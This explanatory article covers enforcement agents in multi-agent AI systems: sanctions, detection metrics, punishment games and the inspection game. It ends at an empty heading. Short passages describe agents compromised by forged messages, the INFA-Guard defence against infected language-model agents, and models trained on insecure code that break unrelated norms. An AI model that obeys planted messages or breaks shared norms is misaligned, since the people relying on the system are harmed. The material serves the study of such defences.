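# Enforcement agents in multi-agent systems: sanctions, reform and the number of enforcers

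## What enforcement agents are and how their success is measured

An enforcement agent, or enforcer, is an artificial agent whose role is to detect and respond to violations by other agents in its group. Suppose that five software agents keep a warehouse's stock record. Each counts the goods on its own shelves and enters the numbers, and the sales desk uses the record to decide which orders to accept. One of the five enters false counts, so the desk promises goods that are not there. A sixth agent, the enforcer, recounts a few shelves every hour and compares its numbers with the entries. It is allowed to correct an entry, take credits from the agent responsible, reset that agent or shut it out. It is less clear whether a second or a tenth enforcer would make the warehouse run even better, because each one adds running costs and can punish the wrong agent.

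The warehouse is a multi-agent system because several agents act in one environment and each agent's actions affect the others. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives a standard formal definition. At each of *T* time steps, each of *n* agents receives an observation and picks an action. The combined actions move the environment to a new state, which gives each agent a new observation and a reward. The agents in the paper run on language models (programs that generate text), and each has a goal written in plain words, such as winning attention for a product on social media.

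A norm is a shared rule about which actions are acceptable, and breaking it is a violation. The warehouse norm is "enter the number you counted". Ye and Steinhardt write norms, such as a ban on toxic posts, in ordinary English and include them in the agents' instructions. A separate language model then reads what each agent did and judges whether it broke a norm. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) instead propose a formal language in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*. An obligation in this language names an agent, a goal, a deadline and a condition that keeps the obligation in force. The agent fulfils the obligation if the goal comes true before the deadline and violates it if the deadline passes first. If the condition lapses, the obligation ends. A formal norm leaves little room for dispute, but it covers only what someone can write as a formula. A norm such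 as "do not mislead customers" still needs a judge, who can make mistakes.

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to a violation or to compliance. Under this definition, a bonus for honest counting is a sanction. For enforcers, the everyday meaning, a penalty, is usually enough. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) sorts penalties for AI agents into deductions from reward, restrictions on capabilities and limits on participation, up to exclusion for a fixed period. Any of these penalties can increase after repeated violations. Ye and Steinhardt use removal, after which an agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

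A penalty can also influence agents that did nothing wrong. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a sanction as information that enters an agent's context (roughly, what it has in view when choosing its next action) and reverses which of two actions the agent is more likely to take. A counting agent also receives such information when it reads in a shared log that a colleague lost credits for a false entry. Counting only the violations an enforcer catches may therefore understate how much good it does. Simulations in which agents cannot see one another's punishments omit this effect.

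### Who does the punishing

Sometimes the victim punishes. For example, a packing agent that lost its bonus because of a false count might refuse to work with the counter again. If an agent that lost nothing does the same, that is third-party punishment. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Modules* that ordinary members of human groups have carried out most third-party punishment, through anything from criticism to exclusion. They also stress that it is costly punishment, meaning that the punisher loses something as well as the target and gets no direct benefit.

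A specialised enforcer is also an outsider to the dispute, but its job is to punish. Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013), in *An Agent-based Simulation Approach to Comparative Analysis of Enforcement Mechanisms*, simulated a network of phones that share downloads, in which some agents acted as police with the network owner's permission to fine others. A central institution applies one set of rules to the whole group, as a platform does when it closes an account. Yan and colleagues argue that a single authority becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems, and that it usually blocks violations outright, which limits what agents can decide for themselves. Ye and Steinhardt turned to reports from peers because a trusted monitor for each agent is also hard to scale.

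Designs often mix these arrangements because punishment involves several tasks. Yan and colleagues describe a process in which a detector notices an action covered by a norm, an evaluator decides whether the action breaks the norm and which sanction fits, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the sanction worked, and a legislator revises the norms. The warehouse enforcer detects, evaluates and executes by itself. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the agents detect and report, while the platform handles removal. Sarkar and colleagues consider groups in which ordinary members deliver the punishment but an institution, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, decides which acts deserve it. Without a shared classification of acts, members who are willing to punish may each punish different things.

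The enforcer can have duties of its own. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent named alice has three seconds to reach a goal and incurs a fine if it fails, unless it is in an emergency. A second agent, bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine. If bob fails, the sanction is removal from the system.

"The number of enforcers" is therefore ambiguous unless a designer specifies which job the extra agents do. For example, adding ten detectors that report to one slow evaluator may only lengthen the evaluator's queue.

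### Blocking a violation or answering it

Some designs need no enforcer because they make violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation. The warehouse could take its counts directly from scales under the shelves, so that no agent could enter a false one. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) notes that agents lose some autonomy under regimentation. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that someone must be able to build the barrier, and that it allows no exceptions, even for a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. Balke and colleagues add that people frequently get around purely technical barriers in open systems.

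Enforcement leaves agents free to choose but attaches consequences to their choices. A passenger can board a train without a ticket but then owes a fine, and the guard can remove a passenger who refuses to pay.

A reliable barrier that is easy to put in place should work better than any number of enforcers, because it makes violations impossible and nobody has to detect them. Enforcers are for cases where no such barrier exists, such as judging whether an advertisement is misleading, which no instrument can determine.

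### Offenders, and what an enforcer can do about them

The false counts in the warehouse could have different causes. The agent may be avoiding the effort of counting. It may be working for a rival and trying to make the warehouse fail. Or it may be an honest counter that received a forged message telling it to halve every number. The entries look the same in all three cases, but each case needs a different remedy.

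An agent that skips the counting to save effort is self-interested and breaks a norm only while it benefits from doing so. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, call such participants rational and assume that they deviate from a protocol if and only if this raises their net benefit. The "utility agents" of Balke and colleagues similarly weigh the energy they would save by cheating against the likely fine.

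The rival's agent is malicious. Balke and colleagues define malicious agents as those that try to undermine the system regardless of cost, and theirs always cheat. Aiyer and colleagues use a broader class, "Byzantine", for participants that may deviate for any reason, including malicious, misconfigured, broken and compromised machines. This broad class suits their purpose because they wanted a backup service that provably keeps working as long as Byzantine members number at most (*n* − 2)/3, or ten out of 32, and such a proof does not depend on why a machine misbehaves. An enforcer, however, needs to know why in order to choose a response.

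The counter with the forged message is compromised, meaning that it began as a compliant agent and now does harm because of what it was told. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a near equivalent, the "infected" agent, for groups of language models that exchange messages. The attacker does not directly control an infected agent, which resists the attack in its first reply but fails to in some later round. The line between malicious and compromised is a little blurred even here, because the attackers in these experiments are themselves language models with tampered instructions, memories or tools. Malicious agents are tampered with directly, whereas the tampering reaches compromised agents through their neighbours.

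The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* distinguishes deterrence, incapacitation and reform as aims of criminal punishment, and an enforcement agent might have any of them. Deterrence uses the threat of a penalty, which can discourage onlookers as well as offenders who have already been punished. Incapacitation takes away the opportunity to offend without changing the offender's motives; among software agents, this mostly means removing the agent. Reform changes the offender's dispositions so that it complies and stays in the system. Reform is slow and uncertain with people, but with software it can take a single operation. For example, Tamang and Bora (2025), in *Enforcement Agents*, simulated a drone patrol in which the enforcer switches a malicious drone back to compliance.

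Deterrence suits only self-interested agents, and only if they weigh the consequences before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that many people offend on impulse, and evidence that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the penalty. A malicious agent, by definition, goes ahead whatever the fine. A compromised agent is following the instructions it has, and a threat against false counting gives it no reason to stop if it has no sign that its counts are false.

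Reform suits a compromised agent because removing the bad input may restore the original agent. This is why Zhou and colleagues' defence corrects infected agents' replies but replaces attackers. An enforcer can reform a malicious agent only if it has the technical power to overwrite whatever makes the agent malicious, which it will often lack when someone else owns the agent. If an agent is self-interested, it is usually simpler to change its payoffs than to reform it.

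Removal can stop any of them, but the system loses whatever useful work the agent was doing. That loss is easiest to justify for a malicious agent and hardest for a compromised one. Removal also fails if the offender returns immediately. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, locking up drug dealers similarly does not appear to reduce drug crime, because others quickly take their place. Aiyer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a trusted authority controls who may join and that a new identity is expensive to obtain. Removal is a weak sanction on a platform where an owner can register a new agent in seconds.

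Some offenders fit none of these descriptions well. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of their agents on bad advice or insecure code, and these agents then broke unrelated norms in the simulations. They are hardly malicious in the ordinary sense, since nobody had instructed them to do harm, but the fault is in the trained model, so correcting one message would not remove it.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of runs in which the system reaches its goal. For the warehouse, this might be the share of weeks in which every accepted order ships. Designers care about this measure most, but it is coarse, because a week that fails in its last hour counts the same as one that fails on Monday morning.

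The detection rate is the share of offenders that the enforcers catch. It differs from the detection probability, the chance that at least one enforcer notices a given violation. If each false count has an independent 10% chance of discovery, an agent that enters ten has about a 65% chance of being caught at least once.

An enforcer's detection rate has to be weighed against its false positives, the compliant agents it wrongly sanctions. Ye and Steinhardt track the share of bad agents removed and the share of good agents removed in each round. To get a single score, they plot one share against the other and divide the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. Half the agents in their populations are bad, which gives an enforcer fewer false positives per offender caught than it would have if bad agents were rare. If an enforcer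 removes 80% of offenders and 10% of compliant agents, then in a population of 100 with 50 offenders it removes 40 offenders and 5 compliant agents. With only 5 offenders, it removes 4 of them and 9 or 10 compliant agents.

These figures also depend on how accurately the judge decides who was guilty. Ye and Steinhardt checked their judge against a more expensive one, and the two agreed on 81 to 89% of agents. The cheaper judge tended to miss violations, so some of the removals they count as mistakes may have been deserved.

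Net benefit is the benefit of enforcement minus its costs. Balke and colleagues, for example, include the energy that their police agents consume in the network's total. Suppose that one warehouse enforcer prevents failed orders worth 30 credits a day, costs 10 credits a day to run and does 5 credits' worth of damage a day through wrongful sanctions. The net benefit is 15 credits a day. If a second enforcer with the same costs prevents another 12 credits' worth of failures a day, the success rate rises but the net benefit falls by 3 credits, to 12.

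Time to resolution is the time from the first violation until an enforcer has stopped the offender, by whatever means, and shorter is better. It is easy to confuse with survival time, which is how long the system keeps going before it fails, because simulations often report both in "steps". For survival time, longer is better. For example, a warehouse run might last at most 100 steps, with the false counts beginning at step 1. With no enforcer, the record becomes useless at step 20 and the run ends. With one enforcer, the offender is stopped by step 7 and the warehouse is still working at step 100. Time to resolution is then 6 steps, while survival has risen from 20 steps to 100. Misreading the survival figures as resolution times would make the enforcer appear to have slowed resolution fivefold. Tamang and Bora's "steps" are survival times, with a limit of 1,200.

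Resolution times can also mislead, because a run in which nobody ever catches the offender has no resolution time. Leaving such runs out of the average makes a weak enforcer look more effective than it is.

### What a returns curve can look like

A returns curve shows how any one of these outcomes changes with the number of enforcers. The marginal return is the change from adding one more enforcer. The invented figures below show three possible curves for the warehouse, each starting from a daily value of 40 credits with no enforcer.

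| Enforcers | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns | Non-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 60 | 42 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 48 | 70 |
| 3 | 75 | 60 | 66 |
| 4 | 77 | 80 | 55 |

With diminishing returns, each enforcer still helps, but less than the one before: 20 credits, then 10, then 5, then 2. Returns should diminish when enforcers work independently, because a second agent recounting shelves at random will sometimes recount one the first has already checked.

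With increasing returns, each gain is larger than the last, as in 2, 6, 12 and 20. This can happen when enforcers need one another, for instance if several must agree before the warehouse shuts anyone out. If the outcome has a maximum, such as 100% for a success rate, a curve that steepens at first must eventually flatten.

A non-monotonic curve rises and then falls. In the last column, the third enforcer takes away 4 credits and the fourth takes away 11, because running costs and wrongful sanctions exceed the remaining gains. Balke and colleagues found a similar reversal in their phone network when they counted the energy the police used.

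As enforcers are added, different measures of the same system can follow different curves. Detection may keep rising slowly after net benefit has started to fall, and time to resolution should fall if the enforcers are effective. The range of enforcer numbers tested also matters. Tamang and Bora ran their patrol with zero, one and two enforcers, which gives two marginal returns. These show whether the second enforcer added more than the first in those runs, but they cannot reveal a peak at three or ten enforcers.

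## Why an uninvolved agent would pay to punish

The owner of a warehouse can assign an agent to punish false counts. In a group with no owner, an agent that notices a false count must decide whether to spend its own credits on punishing it, and an agent that lost nothing has little obvious reason to do so. Economists study this decision with the public goods game, in which players choose how much to give to a pool that benefits the whole group.

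### The public goods game

Suppose that four agents start with 20 credits each. Every credit they put into the pool grows to 1.6 credits, and the four share the pool equally whether or not they contributed. An agent that contributes *c* credits therefore ends with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four agents).

Each agent ends with 32 credits if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But if three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 44 and the others with 24. An agent that takes its share without contributing is called a free-rider. A contributed credit returns only 0.4 to the agent that gave it, so an agent gains 12 credits by withholding all 20, whatever the others do. If all four withhold for this reason, each ends with 20 credits instead of 32.

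A second stage lets the agents see one another's contributions and pay to punish. Each credit a punisher spends takes 3 from the target. The free-rider gained 12 by withholding, so losing more than 12 to punishment would leave it worse off than if it had contributed. Five credits of punishment are enough, because the free-rider loses 15 and ends with 29, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing.

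Someone still has to spend the 5 credits. In a single round the punisher gets nothing back, so an agent that cares only about its own credits will not punish, and a free-rider that knows this will not be deterred. Repeating the game helps a little. If the free-rider responds to punishment by contributing its 20 credits in the next round, each of the others receives 8 more credits. An agent that paid all 5 credits for the punishment comes out 3 ahead, but one that left the punishing to somebody else comes out 8 ahead. Benefiting from punishment while leaving others to pay for it is called second-order free-riding, and even an agent that contributes to the pool in full may do it.

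*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect (refuse to cooperate). If a share *y* of the population defects and a punisher loses *ε* points each time it punishes a defector, it earns *ε* × *y* less per encounter than an agent that cooperates but never punishes. When *ε* is 0.6 and half the population defects, the gap is 0.3 points. Punishers and plain cooperators earn the same only when no defectors are left, and the number of punishers can then fall by chance until defection is profitable again.

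### What people do in the laboratory

People often punish even when they gain nothing from it. In an experiment published in 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students play the public goods game in groups of four with 20 money units each. A player could give up one unit to take three away from another member. The experimenters regrouped the players after every round so that nobody met the same person twice, and a punisher therefore could not profit later from the target's better behaviour. Average contributions started slightly above half the endowment without the punishment option and close to 60% with it. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary of the results, contributions then rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they could not. Fehr and Gächter called this behaviour altruistic punishment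 and attributed it mainly to anger at free-riders.

These punishers still belonged to the group that the free-rider had let down. In 2004 Fehr and another economist, Urs Fischbacher, tested outsiders. In one game, player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had none. An outsider, player C, had 50 points and could spend them to punish A, with each point spent again taking three from A. Whenever A gave less than half, about 60% of the 22 outsiders punished. If A gave nothing, the outsiders spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from A. That still left A with 58 points, 8 more than A would have had by sharing equally.

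The experimenters also added an outsider to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player could keep 10 points (defect) or hand them to the other player (cooperate), which tripled them. About 46% of outsiders punished a player who defected while the partner cooperated. Only 21% punished when both players defected, and they spent much less on it. The outsiders were apparently enforcing a rule such as "cooperate with those who cooperate". An artificial enforcer that looked only at each agent's own action would misapply this rule, because it also depends on what the partner does.

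Victims punished more severely than outsiders. In further sessions of the sharing game, victims took 13.6 points from A for every 10 that A withheld, and outsiders took 6.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gained a player 10 points. Victims took an average of 25.2 points from a defector, while outsiders took 9.3 from a defector whose partner had cooperated. Violations were therefore profitable when the only possible punisher was an outsider, but not when it was the victim. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, also found that outsiders punish less, but they point out that Fehr and Fischbacher's result may depend on having only one outsider. Two outsiders who each punished at the average rate would take 18.6 points from the defector, more than the 10 gained, provided neither left the punishing to the other.

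*Social norms and human cooperation*, a review of such experiments by Fehr and Fischbacher, concludes that sanctions are decisive for enforcing norms and that the motives behind them are largely unselfish. Critics doubt that people punish as readily outside the laboratory. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that the experiments measure a willingness to punish but do not show that it sustains cooperation in everyday life. He found no good evidence that small societies without formal government rely on individuals who punish at their own expense. Laboratory conditions certainly favour punishment, because the outsider knows exactly what the offender did, spends money that the experimenters supplied and stays anonymous, so the offender cannot retaliate. People given a way to punish may also feel that they are supposed to use it. Fehr and Fischbacher tried to limit this by writing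 "deduction points" instead of "punishment" in their instructions.

The experiments may also have reduced punishment, because the outsiders had to state in advance how they would respond to each possible gift, which may have made them less angry than an actual insult would. Researchers who ran similar games in 15 societies found some willingness to punish in all of them, though the amounts varied widely, so the behaviour is not peculiar to Swiss students. The experiments are good evidence that many people will pay to punish a stranger, but a poor guide to how often people do it when finding the offender takes effort and punishing might start a fight.

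### Axelrod's norms game and metanorms game

A designer cannot count on software agents to be angry at free-riders. If the agents copy whatever earns most, punishing has to survive on its results. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this situation in 1986 with a population of 20 agents. Each has two traits that range from 0 to 1: boldness, which governs how readily it breaks a norm, and vengefulness, the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. In the norms game, each agent's turn has three steps:

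1. The program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given agent will see a violation. The agent whose turn it is knows *S*.
2. If the agent's boldness is greater than *S*, it breaks the norm. It gains 3 points and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. Each agent that sees the violation decides whether to punish. Punishing costs the punisher 2 points and the offender 9.

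After each agent has had four turns, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents that scored well above average leave two copies, those well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional random mutations change the traits.

If *S* is 0.3 and every agent has a vengefulness of 0.5, an average of 5.7 agents see a violation and about 2.9 of them punish it, so the offender loses nearly 26 points for a gain of 3. Boldness therefore falls at first. But vengeful agents lose 2 points each time they punish, while forgiving agents get the same protection without that loss. Vengefulness then falls, and once it is low, boldness is advantageous again. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got mixed outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations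 and confirmed that it almost always collapses.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. In the metanorms game, an agent that sees a violation and doesn't punish it can itself be punished. Each of the 18 agents other than the offender and the lenient agent notices the leniency with the same probability *S* and, if it does, punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishing again takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the target. With *S* at 0.3 and vengefulness at 0.5, a lenient agent saves 2 points but loses about 24 on average. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs.

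This success was mostly temporary. When Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game for longer, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations but had usually collapsed by the end. Once the norm is established and boldness is very low, agents break it only when *S* is close to zero, and then hardly anyone can catch a lenient agent either. If *S* is 0.01, a lenient agent expects to lose only 1.6 points even when all the others are fully vengeful, less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing. Vengefulness also drifts at random during long periods without violations, because it doesn't affect anyone's score. If it is low when an agent next breaks the norm, the punishment is too weak to restore order.

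The result also depends on details that Axelrod had little reason to think important. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the points an agent loses by punishing leniency and the points the lenient agent loses. They consider the smaller figures more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late but seldom at those who fail to complain about it. The norm also collapsed sooner with a lower mutation rate and with some equally plausible rules for copying successful agents. Oddly, raising the gain from a violation from 3 points to 10 kept the norm in place in almost all runs, because more agents were tempted to break it and the others had more chances to catch and punish leniency. Designers might get the same benefit by occasionally planting a false count to test whether the enforcers react.

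Axelrod had also assumed that an agent is exactly as willing to punish leniency as to punish violations. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, made these separate traits. In large populations where every agent could observe every other, the willingness to punish leniency fell to zero, because punishing lowered an agent's own payoff and nobody penalised those who didn't do it. This was the free-rider problem again, one level up. The norm could still survive, because a single mutant that punished leniency could affect the whole population. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, re-ran Axelrod's model and broadly supported his results. They found that the two traits did not need to be linked, although metanorms failed between groups of unequal power. The results of the two re-runs therefore conflict on the link. Because the model is so sensitive,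 a designer should not rely on metanorms to keep enforcers working indefinitely.

### When punishers have limited budgets

Axelrod's agents can punish as often as they like. In *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, Mahmoud, Miles and Luck (2016) gave each agent a fixed budget for punishing, renewed every round. A real sensor, for example, has limited battery power for policing its neighbours. They used a version of the metanorms game in which 1,000 agents learn from their own results. The agents were arranged in a ring, and each could observe and punish only a certain number of neighbours.

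The budgets ran out quickly. When an agent with four neighbours breaks the norm, each neighbour decides whether to punish it. If all four are lenient, and each of them has four neighbours too, 16 decisions about punishing leniency follow. Each punishment used 2 units. A budget of 12 units kept the norm in place for agents with up to 12 neighbours but failed with more, and budgets of 8 and 6 units worked for up to 8 and 6 neighbours. In all three cases the limit was one unit per neighbour, half the amount needed for a single punishment. Beyond the limit, violations were common even though vengefulness stayed high, because the agents had spent their budgets on the first few offenders.

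Mahmoud and colleagues first adjusted each punishment to the offender's record, so that agents spent less on punishing those that rarely offended. This reduced violations but did not establish the norm in larger neighbourhoods. They then had each agent divide its remaining budget by its number of neighbours and multiply that share by the ratio of the offender's violation rate to the neighbourhood average. For example, an agent with 12 units and 16 neighbours has 0.75 units for each, so it spends 1.5 units on a neighbour that offends twice as often as the average.

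With this method, the norm took hold in every run with 16 neighbours and a budget of 12 units. Each punishment was small, but several neighbours punished the same offender and the penalties added up. The method also helped in networks where a few agents have many connections and most have few. Fixed punishments needed a budget of at least 50 units there, punishments based on the offender's record needed 10, and the budget-aware version needed 4.

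Agents that used their resources freely therefore failed in larger neighbourhoods, while those that rationed them did better. Each extra neighbour is a possible offender as well as a possible punisher, so this does not quite test the effect of adding enforcers. But it suggests that a group of enforcers can have enough resources in total and still fail because it budgets them poorly.

### Paying into a common fund

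In the cases discussed so far, each punisher pays for its own punishments, an arrangement researchers call peer punishment. In pooled punishment, agents pay into a standing fund before anyone has offended, and the fund pays for enforcement, as taxes pay for police.

A fund alone does not remove second-order free-riding. Suppose the four agents in the public goods game each pay a fee of 2 credits into a fund, which buys punishment at the usual rate of one credit for every three deducted from the punished agent. If everyone contributes to the public pool and pays the fee, each ends with 30 credits. An agent that contributes to the pool but skips the fee ends with 32, so every agent has an incentive to skip it.

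Free-riding becomes profitable again if even one other agent skips the fee. When one agent withholds both its contribution and its fee and the other three pay theirs, the fund holds 6 credits, enough to take 18 from the free-rider and leave it with 26. If only two pay, the fund holds 4 credits and can take only 12. The free-rider then ends with 32, more than the 30 it would have had by contributing and paying.

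For this reason the fund must also pay for punishing agents that do not pay into it. A penalty of 3 credits for a missing fee is enough here, because it leaves the offender with 29 credits, one fewer than if it had paid. Missing fees are also easier to detect than missing peer punishments. The fund's records show who has paid even when nobody has broken the main norm, but an agent that would never punish looks like a willing punisher until a violation occurs.

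The mathematician Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared pooled and peer punishment in 2010, in a model where agents copy those who do better and can decline to take part in the joint project. Pooled punishment won out if it also covered agents who did not pay into the fund; otherwise, peer punishment did. A group that chooses a fund gains stability but gives up some income, because its members keep paying the fee even when there is no one to punish, whereas peer punishers spend nothing once everyone complies.

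### Rewarding and penalising the enforcers

An enforcer that a system's owner installs and pays for is closer to an institution than to any of these volunteers. It keeps punishing even if punishing is unprofitable, so the other agents cannot outcompete it. The owner still has to decide whether to support agents that punish on their own initiative or stop them as vigilantes.

Nguyen and colleagues modelled this choice with 10,000 agents on a grid. Each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and tends to copy neighbours that earn more. The population starts with equal numbers of defectors, plain cooperators, punishers and rewarders. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate, but punishers also pay to penalise defectors, and rewarders pay to give a bonus to others that cooperate. An outside institution can raise or lower any type's earnings by 1 point per encounter, and spends the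 same amount to do so.

| What the institution does | Cooperation on the grid |
|---|---|
| Rewards plain cooperators | No higher than with no institution |
| Rewards punishers, alone or with rewarders | Among the highest of the reward schemes |
| Penalises defectors only | Highest of the penalty schemes |
| Penalises defectors and punishers | Higher than with no institution, but clearly lower than when it penalises defectors only |
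| Penalises rewarders only | Lower than with no institution |
| Penalises punishers, alone or with rewarders | Close to zero |

The cost of punishing explains much of this pattern. A punisher earns *ε* × *y* less than a plain cooperator, so a subsidy larger than that puts the punisher ahead. When punishing costs 0.6 points, a subsidy of 1 point is always enough, and in these simulations subsidised punishers drove plain cooperators to extinction. Rewarding plain cooperators, who are second-order free-riders, widens the gap. Penalising punishers is doubly harmful because they both cooperate and hold defectors back.

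The advice to spend nothing on plain cooperators may not apply everywhere. In a mathematical version where any agent could meet any other, a reward of 1 point for plain cooperators moved the population towards cooperation. The rewards and penalties for punishers and rewarders were a twelfth of that size, so the comparison does not show which group is the better target for a given sum.

On the grid, the choice of target mattered only when a punishment took much more from its target than from the punisher. Punishers lost 0.6 points, and cooperation fell almost to zero under every scheme if defectors lost only 0.4 points or 1 point. The schemes differed when defectors lost 3 points, but even then, penalising defectors preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation, and defectors survived in every outcome. The institution's 1-point penalty was too small to cancel the 2 points an agent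 gained by defecting against a cooperator.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the population's total earnings after subtracting what the institution spent. By this measure, peer rewards did better than peer punishment, although punishment produced more cooperation. A reward transfers points between agents and can raise the total if the recipient gains more than the giver spends. A punishment that costs 0.6 points and takes 3 leaves the population 3.6 points poorer, so it raises the total only if the cooperation it secures adds more than that.

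## How detection and penalties deter self-interested agents

Before a self-interested agent breaks a norm, it compares the gain with the penalty and allows for the chance that the penalty never comes. If it cares only about its average earnings, it complies when

detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation.

The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. Suppose a warehouse agent saves 2 credits' worth of effort by making up a number instead of counting a shelf, and the fine for a false count is 10 credits. If the enforcer rechecks 10% of the shelves, the expected penalty is 1 credit and the agent cheats. If it rechecks 30%, the expected penalty is 3 credits and the agent counts. The break-even point is 20%, which is the gain divided by the fine.

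The owner could instead keep rechecking 10% of the shelves and raise the fine to 30 credits. The expected penalty is again 3 credits, for a third of the work. But an agent that owns only 12 credits cannot pay 30, so its expected penalty is only 1.2 credits. Rare penalties may also deter less than their expected value suggests. *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022) concluded from laboratory games that punishment that arrives only by chance is not enough to sustain cooperation.

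A sanction can also limit what an agent is able to do later, on top of any fine. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, models agents that plan ahead and break a norm when they expect more reward from breaking it than from complying. Such an agent includes the sanction's effect on its future options when it compares the two. For example, a warehouse agent that expects to lose a day's work after a false count would add the lost earnings to the fine.

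No fine, however large, deters an agent that doesn't count credits. A fine also fails to deter an agent that gains more than it loses. If a rival values the warehouse's failure at 1,000 credits, its agent still comes out 990 ahead when the enforcer catches it every time and fines it 10.

### Detecting a violation and acting on it

The rule assumes that every detected violation leads to a penalty. In practice, the evaluator may not follow up when an enforcer flags a false count, because it has a long queue or isn't sure the agent is guilty. The chance of a penalty is then the probability of detection multiplied by the share of detections that lead to a penalty.

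Suppose that the enforcer detects half of all false counts and a reviewer acts on 20% of its reports. The chance of a fine is 10% and the expected penalty is 1 credit, less than the 2 credits an agent gains by cheating. If the owner buys a better detector that finds 80% of false counts, the chance of a fine rises only to 16% and the expected penalty to 1.6 credits. Even a perfect detector would only raise the expected penalty to 2 credits, which equals the gain. If the owner instead keeps the old detector and gets the reviewer to act on half of the reports, the chance of a fine is 25% and the expected penalty is 2.5 credits, so the agents start counting.

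The size of a penalty can affect how often punishers impose it. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) argues that higher fines may make punishers less willing to punish when it is legally uncertain whether an act deserves punishment. In the warehouse, a reviewer who acts on half of the reports when the fine is 10 credits might act on only 15% when it is 20, for fear of ruining an honest agent. With the old detector, doubling the fine would then lower the expected penalty from 2.5 credits to 1.5 and make cheating profitable again.

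### The inspection game

So far the enforcer has rechecked shelves at a fixed rate. If inspecting uses the enforcer's resources and it can choose when to inspect, its choice will depend on how much cheating it expects. Game theorists call this situation the inspection game.

Suppose the enforcer pays 1 credit for each recheck and earns 4 credits for each false count it finds. The agent still gains 2 credits from a false count and loses 10 if the enforcer finds it.

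| | Enforcer rechecks | Enforcer does not recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters a false count | Agent −8, enforcer +3 | Agent +2, enforcer 0 |
| Agent counts honestly | Agent 0, enforcer −1 | Agent 0, enforcer 0 |

No cell of the table is stable. If the enforcer always rechecks, the agent counts honestly. Rechecking then wastes a credit each time, so the enforcer stops. The agent then starts cheating, so the enforcer goes back to rechecking.

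A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The only one here is mixed, meaning both sides choose at random with particular probabilities. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options, since otherwise the other would always take the better one. Let *x* be the probability that the agent gives a false count. Rechecking earns the enforcer 4*x* − 1 credits on average and not rechecking earns it nothing, so the enforcer is indifferent when *x* is 1/4. Let *y* be the probability that the enforcer rechecks. A false count earns the agent 2 − 10*y* credits on average and an honest count earns it nothing, so the agent is indifferent when *y* is 1/5.

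In general, the violation rate is the cost of inspecting divided by the enforcer's reward for a catch, and the inspection rate is the gain from violating divided by the penalty. A larger penalty therefore reduces inspections but not violations. If the owner doubles the fine to 20 credits, the enforcer rechecks 10% of the shelves instead of 20%, and a quarter of the counts are still false.

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) argues that a higher fine for speeding makes drivers more careful only until the police, finding fewer speeders, cut their patrols. Drivers then speed as often as before. Rewarding compliance has the same result. If the warehouse pays an extra credit for every honest count, whether or not anyone rechecks it, the enforcer rechecks half as often and the agents cheat as much as before.

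Tsebelis called the mistake behind the simple rule the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the decision doesn't affect the weather. A driver who treats the chance of meeting the police as fixed overlooks that the police respond to how people drive.

The owner can still reduce violations by changing the enforcer's payoffs. If a recheck costs half a credit instead of one, the share of false counts falls from 25% to 12.5%. Doubling the reward for a catch has the same effect. Neither change makes the enforcer recheck more often in equilibrium. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect. When both sides try to outsmart each other, changing one side's incentives changes only the other side's behaviour.

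### Does the paradox hold?

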